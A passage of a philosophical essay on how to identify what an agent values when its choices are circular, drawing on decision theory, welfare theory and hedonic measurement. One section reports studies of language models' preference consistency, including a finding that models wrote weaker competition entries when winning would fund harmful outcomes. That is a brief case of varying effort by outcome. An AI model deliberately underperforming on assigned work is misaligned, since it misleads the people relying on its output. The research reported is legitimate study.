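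Averaging also requires the selves' utilities to be on a common scale. The unit of a utility function is arbitrary, so we could multiply all of the tired self's numbers by ten without changing what she values. Her utilities would become 50 for the hospital, 80 for the school and 60 for the bank. With equal weights, the averages would be 29.5, 44 and 33, and the hospital would drop from second place to last. One solution is the zero-one rule, which Pettigrew discusses. It sets each self's worst option at 0 and best option at 1, which restores the order school, hospital, bank. But it assumes that the best and worst options are equally far apart for every self, which would be false if one of them hardly cared which job she took.

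Unanimity needs no weights or common scale. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule amounts to unanimity if each situation brings out a self with her own utility function and every self could face every list. Nora's two selves agree that the school is better than the bank but disagree about how the hospital compares with either, so unanimity leaves the hospital unranked.

### Why representation is cheap

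Least change and averaging always produce a result. Three jobs have only six possible orderings, so at least one must contradict the fewest choices, even if the agent chose by flipping a coin. Finding a closest ordering is therefore not evidence that the agent has a consistent ordering. Some philosophers argue that even a perfect fit would not be enough to show that it does.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, direct this argument at representation theorems, which derive probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. They point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, is struck on the head and acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay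 the same. He is now confident that a certain act would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her to be in danger, but he still prefers to keep her safe. A representation theorem still assigns him the probabilities and utilities it did before the blow, which no longer describe his state of mind.

Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that even a perfectly orderly agent can be represented in different ways. Suppose Nora's choices fit a probability of 0.1 for night work. We could instead say that her confidence runs from 1 to 10, and that it is 1.9 for night work and 9.1 for its absence. On this description, she subtracts 1 from each number and divides by 9 before using it to weigh the outcomes. This predicts the same choices, but the confidences add up to 11, so they are not probabilities, and the rule she follows is not expected utility maximisation.

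One could object to the Holmes example that a state which never leads him to seek Adler's harm can't be a desire to harm her. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this objection and answer that it assumes a link between desires and preferences that the theorem does not supply. They are right, but the assumption is not outlandish. Lewis made a similar one when he identified desires by their typical effects, though on his theory Holmes might have the desire if his brain were now in the state that leads most people to seek someone's harm. On either view, something besides the fit between numbers and choices has to determine what he wants.

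Another limitation of the standard theorems is that they apply only to extremely rational agents. Elliott (2017), in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, develops a theorem for people who do not see everything that follows from what they believe, whose degrees of belief do not obey the laws of probability, and who maximise expected utility only for a limited class of gambles. Its conditions restrict only some of an agent's preferences, so the rest can be irrational. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, gives a theorem that can define probabilities for partly irrational agents.

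With such theorems we could measure the attitudes of many more people, but the theorems don't resolve circular preferences. Elliott thinks that someone who preferred P to Q, Q to R and R to P, and was indifferent about everything else, would plausibly have preferences but no utilities. He suspects we might still be able to assign her utilities within a particular context. If Nora's preferences among some simple gambles were orderly, we might learn a good deal about her from a theorem like his, but we still wouldn't have a ranking of the three jobs.

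### Tests on language models

If a fitted ordering describes what an agent values, it should predict choices that weren't used to fit it, stay the same when the questions are asked differently, and influence what the agent does. Researchers have tried all of these tests on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An experimenter can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, which would be impractical with a human subject. It is an open question whether these models value anything. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether the models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them, and find the evidence inconclusive.

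Interest in the question grew after Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published *Utility Engineering* in 2025. They asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 510 outcomes in 30 categories. According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), Mazeika's team found that the models' preferences were stable, transitive and representable by utility functions, and that larger models were more consistent.

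Ajayi and colleagues doubted that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of outcomes shows much. If Nora prefers the hospital to the school, she should still prefer it when the hospital offers better working conditions. To test this, they took outcomes from the earlier study and had a language model write seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best and differing in a single feature. They called each set of seven a ladder. People checked the versions, and a second language model then tested whether their order was clear. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed.

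They then compared every version with 30 fixed statements about other things, 20 times each, switching the order of the two options half the time. A model with a consistent ordering should choose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones. With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produced 3,000 series of seven percentages, and a series passed only if the percentages never fell from one version to the next better one. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of the series passed. The best result was 80.1 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, and the worst was 10.1 per cent, for a model trained only to predict text.

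When the models chose between two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. The failures arose when they compared each version with an outside statement. A model might prefer a better version to a worse one and the worse one to the outside statement, but prefer the outside statement to the better version, which is a circle much like Nora's.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Without reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3 per cent of the time, the middle one 54.1 per cent and the largest 41.3 per cent. Reasoning before answering helped five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both ways, and it raised the smallest GPT-5.4 to 58.2 per cent. The sixth, GLM-4.5, fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

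The test is very strict, because a series fails if it drops from 50 to 48 per cent at a single step. A chooser with a consistent ordering who sometimes slipped would also fail quite often. Ajayi and colleagues found that most series were close to a steadily rising one, and that a version's place on its ladder helped to predict choices they had set aside when fitting the prediction. But they also report that the models usually chose one option nearly always or nearly never, which makes it harder to dismiss the reversals as random slips. They concede that some neighbouring versions may have been too similar for the models to tell apart. The results suggest preferences that are mostly ordered but have many local reversals, which is less consistency than the earlier study implied but much more than chance would produce.

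Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six language models a description of what a user wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel, and asked about the user's preferences in two ways. The models estimated the most the user would pay for an item, and how much the price of one of two offers would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and both have the same listed price. It should also estimate that the second flight's price would have to rise by $100 to make the user indifferent.

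Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers to each question. They then looked for the dollar values that came closest to the averages. This is also a least-change method, but it minimises squared errors in dollars instead of counting contradicted choices. For flights and apartments, the typical remaining error was between 1.6 and 6.1 per cent of the listed prices, depending on the model. For hotels, it was between 18.9 and 44.9 per cent. The questions fell into nine groups. The inconsistency was too large to be explained by chance in all nine groups for five of the six models, and in four groups for the sixth.

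Some of these inconsistencies would change a decision, because the two ways of asking clearly favoured different offers in 2 to 13 per cent of 48 comparisons. This resembles the human tendency to choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. Ford and colleagues did not test people, though, so we can't tell whether the models were less consistent than people. The three kinds of item also involved different patterns of questions, which makes the large errors for hotels hard to interpret. The models were judging what somebody else would want, so the study is evidence about how well they attribute values, not about any values of their own.

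An agent's values should also affect how hard it tries. If Nora values the hospital job most, we would expect her to prepare more carefully for its interview than for the bank's. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for this effect in seven language models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies, and fitted a utility function to its choices. On average, the functions correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

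Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations. It was told that these were competition entries and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. For each task, the model wrote one version when the sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked high and another when the sponsor would fund one it had ranked low. A panel of three language models judged which version was better without knowing which outcomes had been at stake.

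The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so there was no sign that the models tried harder for what they preferred. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could do better work, however. When Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort, the resulting version won 76.8 per cent of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models did worse when winning would fund something harmful, and their version then won only 40.5 per cent of the time against one written with no outcome at stake.

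That last result makes it harder to argue that the models ignored the sponsor's promise. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that the models had probably been trained to avoid, so the drop in quality may reflect that training rather than a ranking of outcomes. They did not test the most advanced models, and preferences might affect behaviour in other settings. They mention a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. A utility function fitted to a model's choices may therefore predict its advice well but its effort on tasks poorly.

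## What the agent wants on reflection

According to desire theories of the good, someone's life goes better the more she gets of what she wants. Economists often measure welfare this way. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) notes that they frequently assume they can infer people's preferences from their choices. In Nora's case, these theories give no answer until we say which of her desires count, because whichever job she takes, she satisfies one of her three usual preferences and frustrates another.

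A person may also value things beyond her own welfare, as when a parent wants a child to win an award. An interpreter looking for her value ordering can therefore count desires that a theory of welfare leaves out, but interpreters and welfare theorists both have to decide what to do when desires conflict.

### Parfit's addict

We could add up all of a person's desires, counting each satisfied desire in her favor, in proportion to its strength, and each frustrated desire against her. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calls theories of this kind summative. To argue against them, he imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which he will always supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire becomes very painful if you don't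 satisfy it within an hour. Your days will otherwise be as they are now.

You would probably refuse the drug, but your dislike of being an addict might be fairly mild. Suppose it has strength 2 and each morning's craving has strength 10. Without the drug, you satisfy your desire not to be an addict, which adds 2 a day to your total. With the drug, you satisfy the craving but frustrate that desire, which adds 10 − 2 = 8 a day. The summative theory therefore implies that Parfit would benefit you by making you an addict.

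Strong desires for trivial things cause the same difficulty in ordinary life. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, gives the example of a diner who badly wants the waiter to come back with ketchup. People often feel such desires more intensely than their desires for long-term goals. Raibley concludes that well-being depends on a person's values, which her desires do not always reflect.

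One way to exclude the addict's cravings is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in great pain strongly wants it to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, because if she didn't mind her state, it wouldn't be painful. If we ignored her desire, Parfit says, we would have to conclude that the pain isn't bad for her. We could reply that, given her pain, she has nothing against wanting it to stop. But the addict, given her addiction, may likewise have nothing against wanting the injection that will spare her pain an hour from now.

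Parfit's own solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a person's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. You took the morning cravings into account when you decided you would rather not be an addict, so they do not count again. He supports this with a choice between fifty wonderful years and a much longer life that is barely worth living. If each wonderful day satisfied desires worth 100 and each day of the longer life satisfied desires worth 1, the longer life would have the higher total once it lasted more than 5,000 years, but Parfit would still prefer the fifty years.

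Global preferences solve the problem of the addict because her preferences about her life as a whole agree with one another. Nora's global preferences may be circular, because her usual choices between jobs form a circle, and each of them concerns a large enough part of her life that it could express a global preference.

### Wanting to want something

In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He holds that we value something when we desire to desire it. Conditions are ideal when we have full imaginative acquaintance with the thing, meaning that we vividly grasp what it would be like to have it.

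If valuing is desiring to desire, Nora values the school most, then the hospital, then the bank, because she wishes she preferred them in that order. This assumes she would still wish it if she knew the jobs better, and the trial day she has spent at each is some evidence that she would. Most of her choices contradict this ordering, but they do not refute it, because the account is meant to allow for people who act against their values. The conflict does leave the interpreter relying almost entirely on what Nora says she wishes.

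The interpreter also needs to know why Nora has this wish. Millgram's car salesman wanted to like the extras he sold, but only because liking them was good for business. If Nora wants to prefer the school only because her parents would then stop nagging her, her wish is evidence that she values peace at home, but it is little evidence of how she values teaching.

Second-order desires can also conflict. If a friend asked Nora thirty times which of two jobs she wished she preferred, her answers might form a circle too. She might wish she preferred the school job after talking to a teacher, and the hospital job after visiting a patient. We could ask which of these wishes she wishes she had, but her third-order desires might conflict as well. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are still only desires, so adding them to a conflict just increases the number of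 competing desires. We would still need a reason to give Nora's wish to want the school job more weight than her desire for the hospital job.

One reply is that people often form these wishes when they aren't facing a choice, so hunger or the wording of an offer affects the wishes less. If that is true of Nora, her wishes should stay the same when a friend asks about them on different days and in different words. We could test this, but a positive result would show only that her wishes are stable, and people can have stable cravings that they don't value.

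Armstrong uses preferences about preferences differently. He points out that someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose will keep paying to travel in a circle, and that there is nothing wrong with this. His favourite film depends on his mood, and he wants to keep his changes of mood, though he would like more control over them. He concludes that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone's preferences are inconsistent. We also need to know which of their changing preferences they would rather keep.

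By this standard, many of Tversky's students were inconsistent, because most of those he tested thought that people's preferences should be transitive. Davidson's tenant was not inconsistent, because he was content with his circular preferences among three houses. An interpreter can therefore use Armstrong's proposal to identify which conflicts an agent would want to resolve. But the tenant's preferences still don't rank the three houses, even though he approves of them.

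### Desires with full information

Many of the desires we regret depend on ignorance, so another approach is to ask what a person would want if she knew more. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick considered the view that a person's good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of everything he could do. Parfit notes that Sidgwick rejected this view because a well-informed person might still have irrational desires. In 1979, Richard Brandt defended a version of it, on which a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts.

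A fully informed person does not always want what her less informed self should want. A fully informed Nora would not want to phone the hospital to ask about night work, because she would already know the answer, but the actual Nora should phone. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed person would want her actual self to want. The informed Nora can want the actual Nora to phone.

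If Nora's circle comes from two conflicting beliefs about nights, information may be all she needs. Information may not help if the value she places on the hospital depends on whether she is thinking of the patients or of the sleep she would lose, because she already knows about both. Thinking vividly about both at once might lead her to a single value, but that value might depend on which she thought about last.

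Raibley mentions another common objection, that a person's idealised self may be too different from her for its preferences to be a reliable guide to her good. Railton can reply that his informed Nora is advising the actual Nora, not choosing for herself, and takes the actual Nora's tastes and limitations into account. But we still need a reason why the actual Nora should care about this advice. Connie Rosati proposed that the advice has authority only if the person, thinking about it under good ordinary conditions, would care what she would want for herself if she were idealised. The authority of the informed standpoint then depends on what the actual person would care about, although this means that different people may need different idealisations.

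### Comparing whole lives

A person's preferences may also depend on which life she leads. In one of Parfit's examples, he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would never regret either choice. If never regretting a choice made it the better one, each evening would be better than the other. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes the reverse case, in which you would prefer to be unmarried if you got married, and married if you did not.

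Parfit's solution is to consider what he would prefer after each choice, and how strongly. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, staying at home is better. This method requires a common scale for the strength of preferences across two versions of the same person, which Parfit's example does not supply. We met the same problem when averaging the utilities of Nora's different selves.

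Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that there may be no informed standpoint from which someone could know what each life was like and compare them all. Suppose an idealised Nora lived as a nurse, then as a teacher, then as a banker, and remembered each life. Her memories would affect how she experienced the later lives, so she could never find out what it was like to be a banker who had known no other work. If she instead forgot each life before beginning the next and recovered all the memories at the end, we would have little reason to trust her judgement after that experience. She might even think her actual self so limited by comparison that it would be better off dead.

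Rosati objected in 1995 that a person's character affects how a life seems to her. A cautious person and a bold one notice different things about the same life, and nobody can fully take up both points of view at once. An idealised Nora must have some character, which will make some lives more appealing to her than others.

One reply is to allow several informed standpoints and ascribe only the comparisons on which they agree. If Nora would put the school above the bank whichever life she had experienced last, we can say that she values it more. If her ranking of the hospital and the school depended on the order in which she experienced the lives, we would leave those two unranked. This gives up a complete ordering of lives, but it may keep much of what an interpreter needs. Nora is choosing between three jobs, and she could learn a good deal about each from people who do it, without living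 every life she might have led.

### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists study how people's choices depart from the standard model of rational choice. Many have proposed helping people satisfy their "true" preferences, which their choices do not always reveal. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein compare people's actual decisions with those they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Thoma (2020) calls the aim behind such work anti-paternalist, because these economists try to measure people's welfare without replacing their judgements with someone else's.

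Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists have no evidence that people have such preferences. They discuss an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said at what prices they would sell it. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. An economist who regards the reluctance to give things up as a bias will correct the $7.12, while one who thinks people undervalue what they don't yet own will correct the $3.12.

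Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, describes an approach that trusts only choices made after rational deliberation. If people choose snacks impulsively just before eating but more carefully well in advance, then under this approach we should go by their advance choices. However, Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which workers all chose snacks a week ahead, and those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy ones than those who chose after lunch. Both groups chose in advance, so that test doesn't tell us which choices to trust. We could say that hunger distorts judgement, or that people who have just had lunch forget how much they enjoy a chocolate bar.

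Infante and colleagues say that economists who talk of true preferences picture a perfectly rational agent inside each person, trapped in a shell of human psychology. These economists attribute the person's mistakes to the shell, but nobody explains how the agent inside forms its preferences or why they are consistent. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better for him, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front of the counter, just as Joe does.

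If we required SuperReasoner to have a complete ranking, he would have to fill the gap somehow, perhaps arbitrarily, and it would be odd to say that Joe had secretly held that preference all along. The statistician Leonard Savage filled such a gap. When he first saw Allais's puzzle, he made the choices that violate his own sure-thing principle. He then rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he kept his first choice, reversed his second, and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had introduced a third choice and decided to trust it more than the other two. Someone else might trust the original pair and give up the principle.

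Their argument does not rule out all talk of mistakes. They accept that someone who buys identical electricity from the more expensive of two suppliers has probably made a mistake. They also allow a doctor to adjust an unconscious patient's inconsistent survey answers to fit expected utility theory, as long as the doctor does not claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. They call this adjustment regularisation.

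The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues criticise, denies that true preferences require an inner agent. Their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), acknowledges that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. Hausman describes a version of Joe who cares about his health and appearance and regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can tell from these attitudes that this Joe would rather eat fruit, without supposing that some part of him reasons perfectly. The example seems right, because Joe's other attitudes all favour eating fruit. One could go further and define someone's true preferences as those she would have if we made all her attitudes consistent with as few changes as possible. This needs no inner agent either, but Nora's three usual preferences can be made consistent in three ways, each of which changes one of them.

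Inconsistent choices may sometimes involve no mistake to correct. A post on the LSE blogs argues that desires for things like health and tastiness are vague, and that there may be several permissible ways to trade them off. A person who chooses fruit one day and cake the next may have made no mistake. The post concludes that we should presume choices are not mistaken unless we have a specific reason to think otherwise, such as a false belief. We have such a reason in Nora's case if she expects night work in one comparison but not in another. If she knows about the nights each time but weighs them differently, we would presume that she has made no mistake.

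### Joe's plan

In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches tries to identify true preferences with something people actually have. Suppose Joe is committed to his health. He has a lasting positive attitude towards it, believes he has good reasons for this attitude, and doesn't need to reconsider it at every meal. When Joe acts on this commitment, he expresses what DesRoches calls values-based preferences. DesRoches treats satisfying these preferences as evidence that Joe is better off, but doesn't claim that being better off consists in satisfying them.

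Infante and colleagues objected that Joe may also value spontaneity. In the cafeteria he may think this is a good time for cake, and later, in front of the mirror, regret it. They saw no reason to think that he reasons better in front of the mirror than in the cafeteria. DesRoches answers with a series of 100 choices between cake and fruit. Each time Joe is about to choose, he prefers cake now and fruit on the 99 other occasions. When no choice is imminent, he prefers fruit every time. If he always acts on what he wants at the moment of choice, he will eat 100 slices of cake. But he always prefers 100 pieces of fruit to 100 slices of cake, whether or not he is about to choose, so choosing this way leaves him worse off by his own standards.

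This is a good answer to the objection, because it doesn't favour the Joe in front of the mirror. Both Joes agree about the two series, but they may disagree about a series with 90 pieces of fruit and 10 slices of cake, and DesRoches doesn't say how much cake a healthy plan can include. He allows Joe to depart from his plan when a desire is strong enough. Following David Gauthier, he says Joe should give in to a desire only if Joe would be willing to give in to every desire of the same strength. If Joe would accept eating cake at every wedding but not every time he felt peckish, he can eat it at weddings.

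DesRoches acknowledges that his account applies only to people who have such a commitment. It would help with Nora if she were committed to, say, caring for the sick and took the bank job only when she was tired. But she will accept one job, not a series of a hundred, so we cannot look for a pattern of choices that she always prefers. We would need other evidence of her commitments.

### Soup or salad

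A person might instead value whatever she judges that she has most reason to choose. Sharon Street, a metaethical constructivist, holds that what someone has reason to do depends on her own judgements about reasons. Someone who judges that she must get to Rome at once has a reason to take a plane if that is the only way to get there, even if she doesn't realise it. According to Street, judging that she must get to Rome partly consists in being committed to taking the necessary means. Someone who says that she must go to Rome, but also says in full awareness that she has no reason to take the only means of getting there, has not really judged that she must go.

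*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that Street's view runs into trouble when judgements conflict. Suppose you judge that you ought to have something for lunch, and the café has only soup and salad. You judge that you ought to have the soup over the salad, and also the salad over the soup, while knowing that you can't have both. On Street's view, the conflict prevents either from being a genuine judgement, so neither gives you a reason. You then seem to have no reason to order either dish, although both are cheap, filling and tasty.

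Street resolves some conflicts by asking which judgement is more deeply the person's own. For example, someone might judge that she ought to eat a bowl of chilli, but it contains nuts and she is allergic to them. Her judgement that she ought to live a long and healthy life takes priority because so many of her other judgements support it. This test does not resolve the lunch example, because neither of your judgements is deeper than the other.

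Your judgement that you ought to have lunch is not part of the conflict, so perhaps it can supply the missing reasons. Having the soup is sufficient for having lunch, though not necessary. If anyone who ought to achieve an end has some reason to take any sufficient means to it, then you have a reason for each dish. But the same principle would give you a reason to kill yourself, since that would be sufficient to end your hunger, and you surely have no reason to do that. Some philosophers reply that you do have a reason, but one so weak that it would be misleading to mention it. The paper answers that a person may sincerely and deeply judge that she has no such reason at all, and it would be strange for a constructivist to overrule her.

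A constructivist could add the exception that you have a reason to take a sufficient means unless you judge that you have none. The paper calls this ad hoc, because Street allows no such exception for necessary means. But the difference seems justified, because if you refuse the only means to an end, you have given up the end, whereas if you refuse one of several sufficient means, you can still achieve it by another. With this exception, you have no reason to kill yourself, and you have some reason to order each dish unless you have judged that there is none.

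The paper considers two further replies. The first is that you ought to have lunch, so you ought to have the soup or the salad, and perhaps anyone who ought to do one of two things has some reason to do each. This reply has the same problem with unwelcome options as the first proposal, and could make the same exception. The second is that Street could accept that you have no reason to order either dish. She accepts a similar result about a perfectly consistent Caligula, who has reason to torture people if he judges that he does. The paper objects that you, unlike Caligula, are confused and need guidance.

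How odd the result seems also depends on your other judgements. Most people think that if a dish is tasty, that is a reason to eat it, and this judgement would give you a reason to eat both dishes. To create the problem, the paper has to assume that you don't regard any such feature as a reason. Such a person would be very unusual, though the paper points out that Street herself thinks a theory of value must handle purely hypothetical cases.

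Even if these replies succeed, they supply reasons for both dishes without ranking the two. That doesn't matter at lunch, where you can pick either. Suppose Nora judged that she ought to take the hospital job over the school job, the school job over the bank job, and the bank job over the hospital job. On Street's view, none of these judgements would be genuine if she were fully aware that they conflicted. She would still judge that she ought to take a job, and she would keep her general judgements about patients, pupils, sleep and pay. These would give her some reason to take each job. To rank the jobs, she would have to judge how much patients, pupils, sleep and pay matter compared with one another.

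## Pleasure as the measure of value

Patients, pupils, sleep and pay are hard to weigh against one another. A hedonist would compare them by asking how much pleasure each brings Nora. "Hedonism" can refer to any of three claims:

- People ultimately pursue only pleasure and the avoidance of displeasure.
- Only pleasure is good in itself for a person, and only displeasure is bad in itself.
- What a person finds pleasant is evidence of what she values.

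The first claim is about motives, and a parent who gives up sleep to care for a sick child seems to be a counterexample. The second is about welfare, and it could be true even if people often pursue things that do them no good. The third is much weaker, because one thing can be evidence of another without being the same thing, as a fever is evidence of an infection.

Hedonism is attractive when an agent's preferences are inconsistent because it doesn't rely on them to rank options. If every option has an amount of pleasure, ranking the options by that amount gives a complete and transitive ordering, whatever the agent chooses. No assignment of numbers can represent Nora's circular preferences, but her options can be ranked by her enjoyment, which is 7 for the bank, 6 for the school and 5 for the hospital. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) suggest for this reason that economists might get round anomalies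 in people's preferences by measuring their experiences instead.

The resulting order for Nora is bank, school, hospital. It contradicts 20 of her 30 choices, more than any other ordering of the three jobs. Someone who thinks that she pursues only pleasure must say that she is very bad at predicting it. People do make such errors, and Kahneman and Sugden point out that we underestimate how much we will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever we are attending to. But Nora has already spent a day in each job, so an error that made her choose the hospital over the school nine times out of ten would be odd. If only the second claim is true, the ordering tells us what would be good for her, which may not be what she values.

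### From moments to a total

A hedonist needs a way to combine the better and worse moments of a day. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record a person's level of pleasure as a curve. The area between the curve and the zero line would be the person's total happiness over the period recorded.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, worked out what this method assumes. They distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels. In their example, a patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

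The basic measurement is instant utility, which a person reports moment by moment, with zero for a moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues then propose three conditions on the total utility of an episode:

1. Adding a neutral period does not change the total.
2. Raising the instant utility at any moment never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an episode with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

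They prove that, given some technical assumptions about continuity, an ordering of episodes meets these conditions if and only if it ranks them by

total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and leaves zero at zero. An hour of a given pleasure therefore counts the same whenever it happens, and the order of the moments makes no difference.

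The third condition concerns feelings, not activities. A strenuous walk is less appealing after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a computer, so the value of one part of a day appears to depend on the others. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the effects of the morning will show up in how the walk feels. The example therefore doesn't violate the condition, as long as the moment-by-moment reports capture everything that matters. People must also use the same scale for all their reports, which is hard to ensure when the situations are very different.

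The zero point matters when episodes differ in length. Suppose a hospital shift lasts 12 hours, a day at the bank lasts 8, and Nora's scores of 5 for the hospital and 7 for the bank apply to every hour. If she feels neutral at 0, the hospital totals 12 × 5 = 60 and the bank 8 × 7 = 56, so the hospital is better. If she feels neutral at 4, the hospital totals 12 × (5 − 4) = 12 and the bank 8 × (7 − 4) = 24, so the bank is better.

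The function v is a more serious gap. Suppose someone reports a pleasure of 8 for one hour and a displeasure of −2 for five hours. If v leaves these numbers unchanged, the total is 8 − 10 = −2, and the episode was bad. If v doubles every pleasure and leaves displeasures unchanged, the total is 16 − 10 = 6, and the episode was good. Reports that only rank moments are compatible with both. The proof shows that some v exists if an ordering of whole episodes meets the conditions, so somebody must first judge how much mild displeasure a short pleasure can make up for. If we ask Nora, her judgements may be as inconsistent as her choices. A fourth condition removes the need for v, but it requires instant utility to be measurable like temperature, with equal gaps on the scale meaning equal differences in feeling.

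### Cold water and colonoscopies

Measuring experience separately from choice lets psychologists test whether people choose what feels best. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students put one hand in cold water for a short trial and the other hand for a long trial. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14 °C. The long trial began the same way but continued for 30 more seconds, while the experimenters let the water warm gradually to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant, though less so for most of them. Half the students had the long trial first. All the students expected a third trial, and the experimenters let them choose which of the first two to repeat.

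The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and some more, yet 22 of the 32 students chose to repeat it. They had reported their discomfort throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. For 21 of them, discomfort fell by at least two points during the extra 30 seconds, from 8.5 to 4.4 on average, and 17 of these 21 chose the long trial. Only 5 of the other 11 did. In a second experiment, identical but without the continuous reports, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

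Kahneman and colleagues explain this by how people remember pain. We seem to judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments, and give its length hardly any weight. For the 21 students who felt relief, that average was about 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4)/2, or about 6.5, for the long one. Most students could say afterwards which trial had lasted longer, but they did not use this knowledge when they chose, and one muttered that the choice "doesn't seem to make much sense".

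Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested the same idea on 682 hospital patients. For half of them, chosen at random, the doctor left the tip of the colonoscope in place for up to three minutes at the end of the examination, which was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. Nobody told the patients which procedure they were having.

| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
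|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes, out of 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Total discomfort as remembered, out of 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 is worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The effect on memory is small but unlikely to be due to chance, while the effect on behaviour is less certain. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) reports that significantly more patients returned after the extended procedure, but the difference between 48 and 53 per cent could easily be due to chance. It became significant only when Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one and what the doctors found.

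Memory is some guide to how intense an experience was. In the colonoscopy trial, patients' average pain predicted their later ratings better than either the worst moment or the last few minutes alone. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results from many studies and found that the average of the worst and last moments predicted people's judgements about as well as the overall average did, and that the length of the experience had essentially no effect. Ordinary days may be different. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes a study of three national samples in which people's ratings of a whole day followed the average of its moments, weighted by how long each lasted, and largely ignored the end. So Nora's scores may be fair summaries of her trial days even if she gave them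 in the evening, though one day is poor evidence of how a job will feel after five years.

Kahneman and colleagues think the students who chose the long trial were mistaken about their own values. None of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile, and Kahneman and colleagues doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have chosen to keep a hand in the water. When people compare written descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side, they almost always choose the short one. This is a good case for calling the choice a mistake, but it rests on the students' own wish for less pain rather than on hedonism. The students failed to apply that wish because they were choosing between memories.

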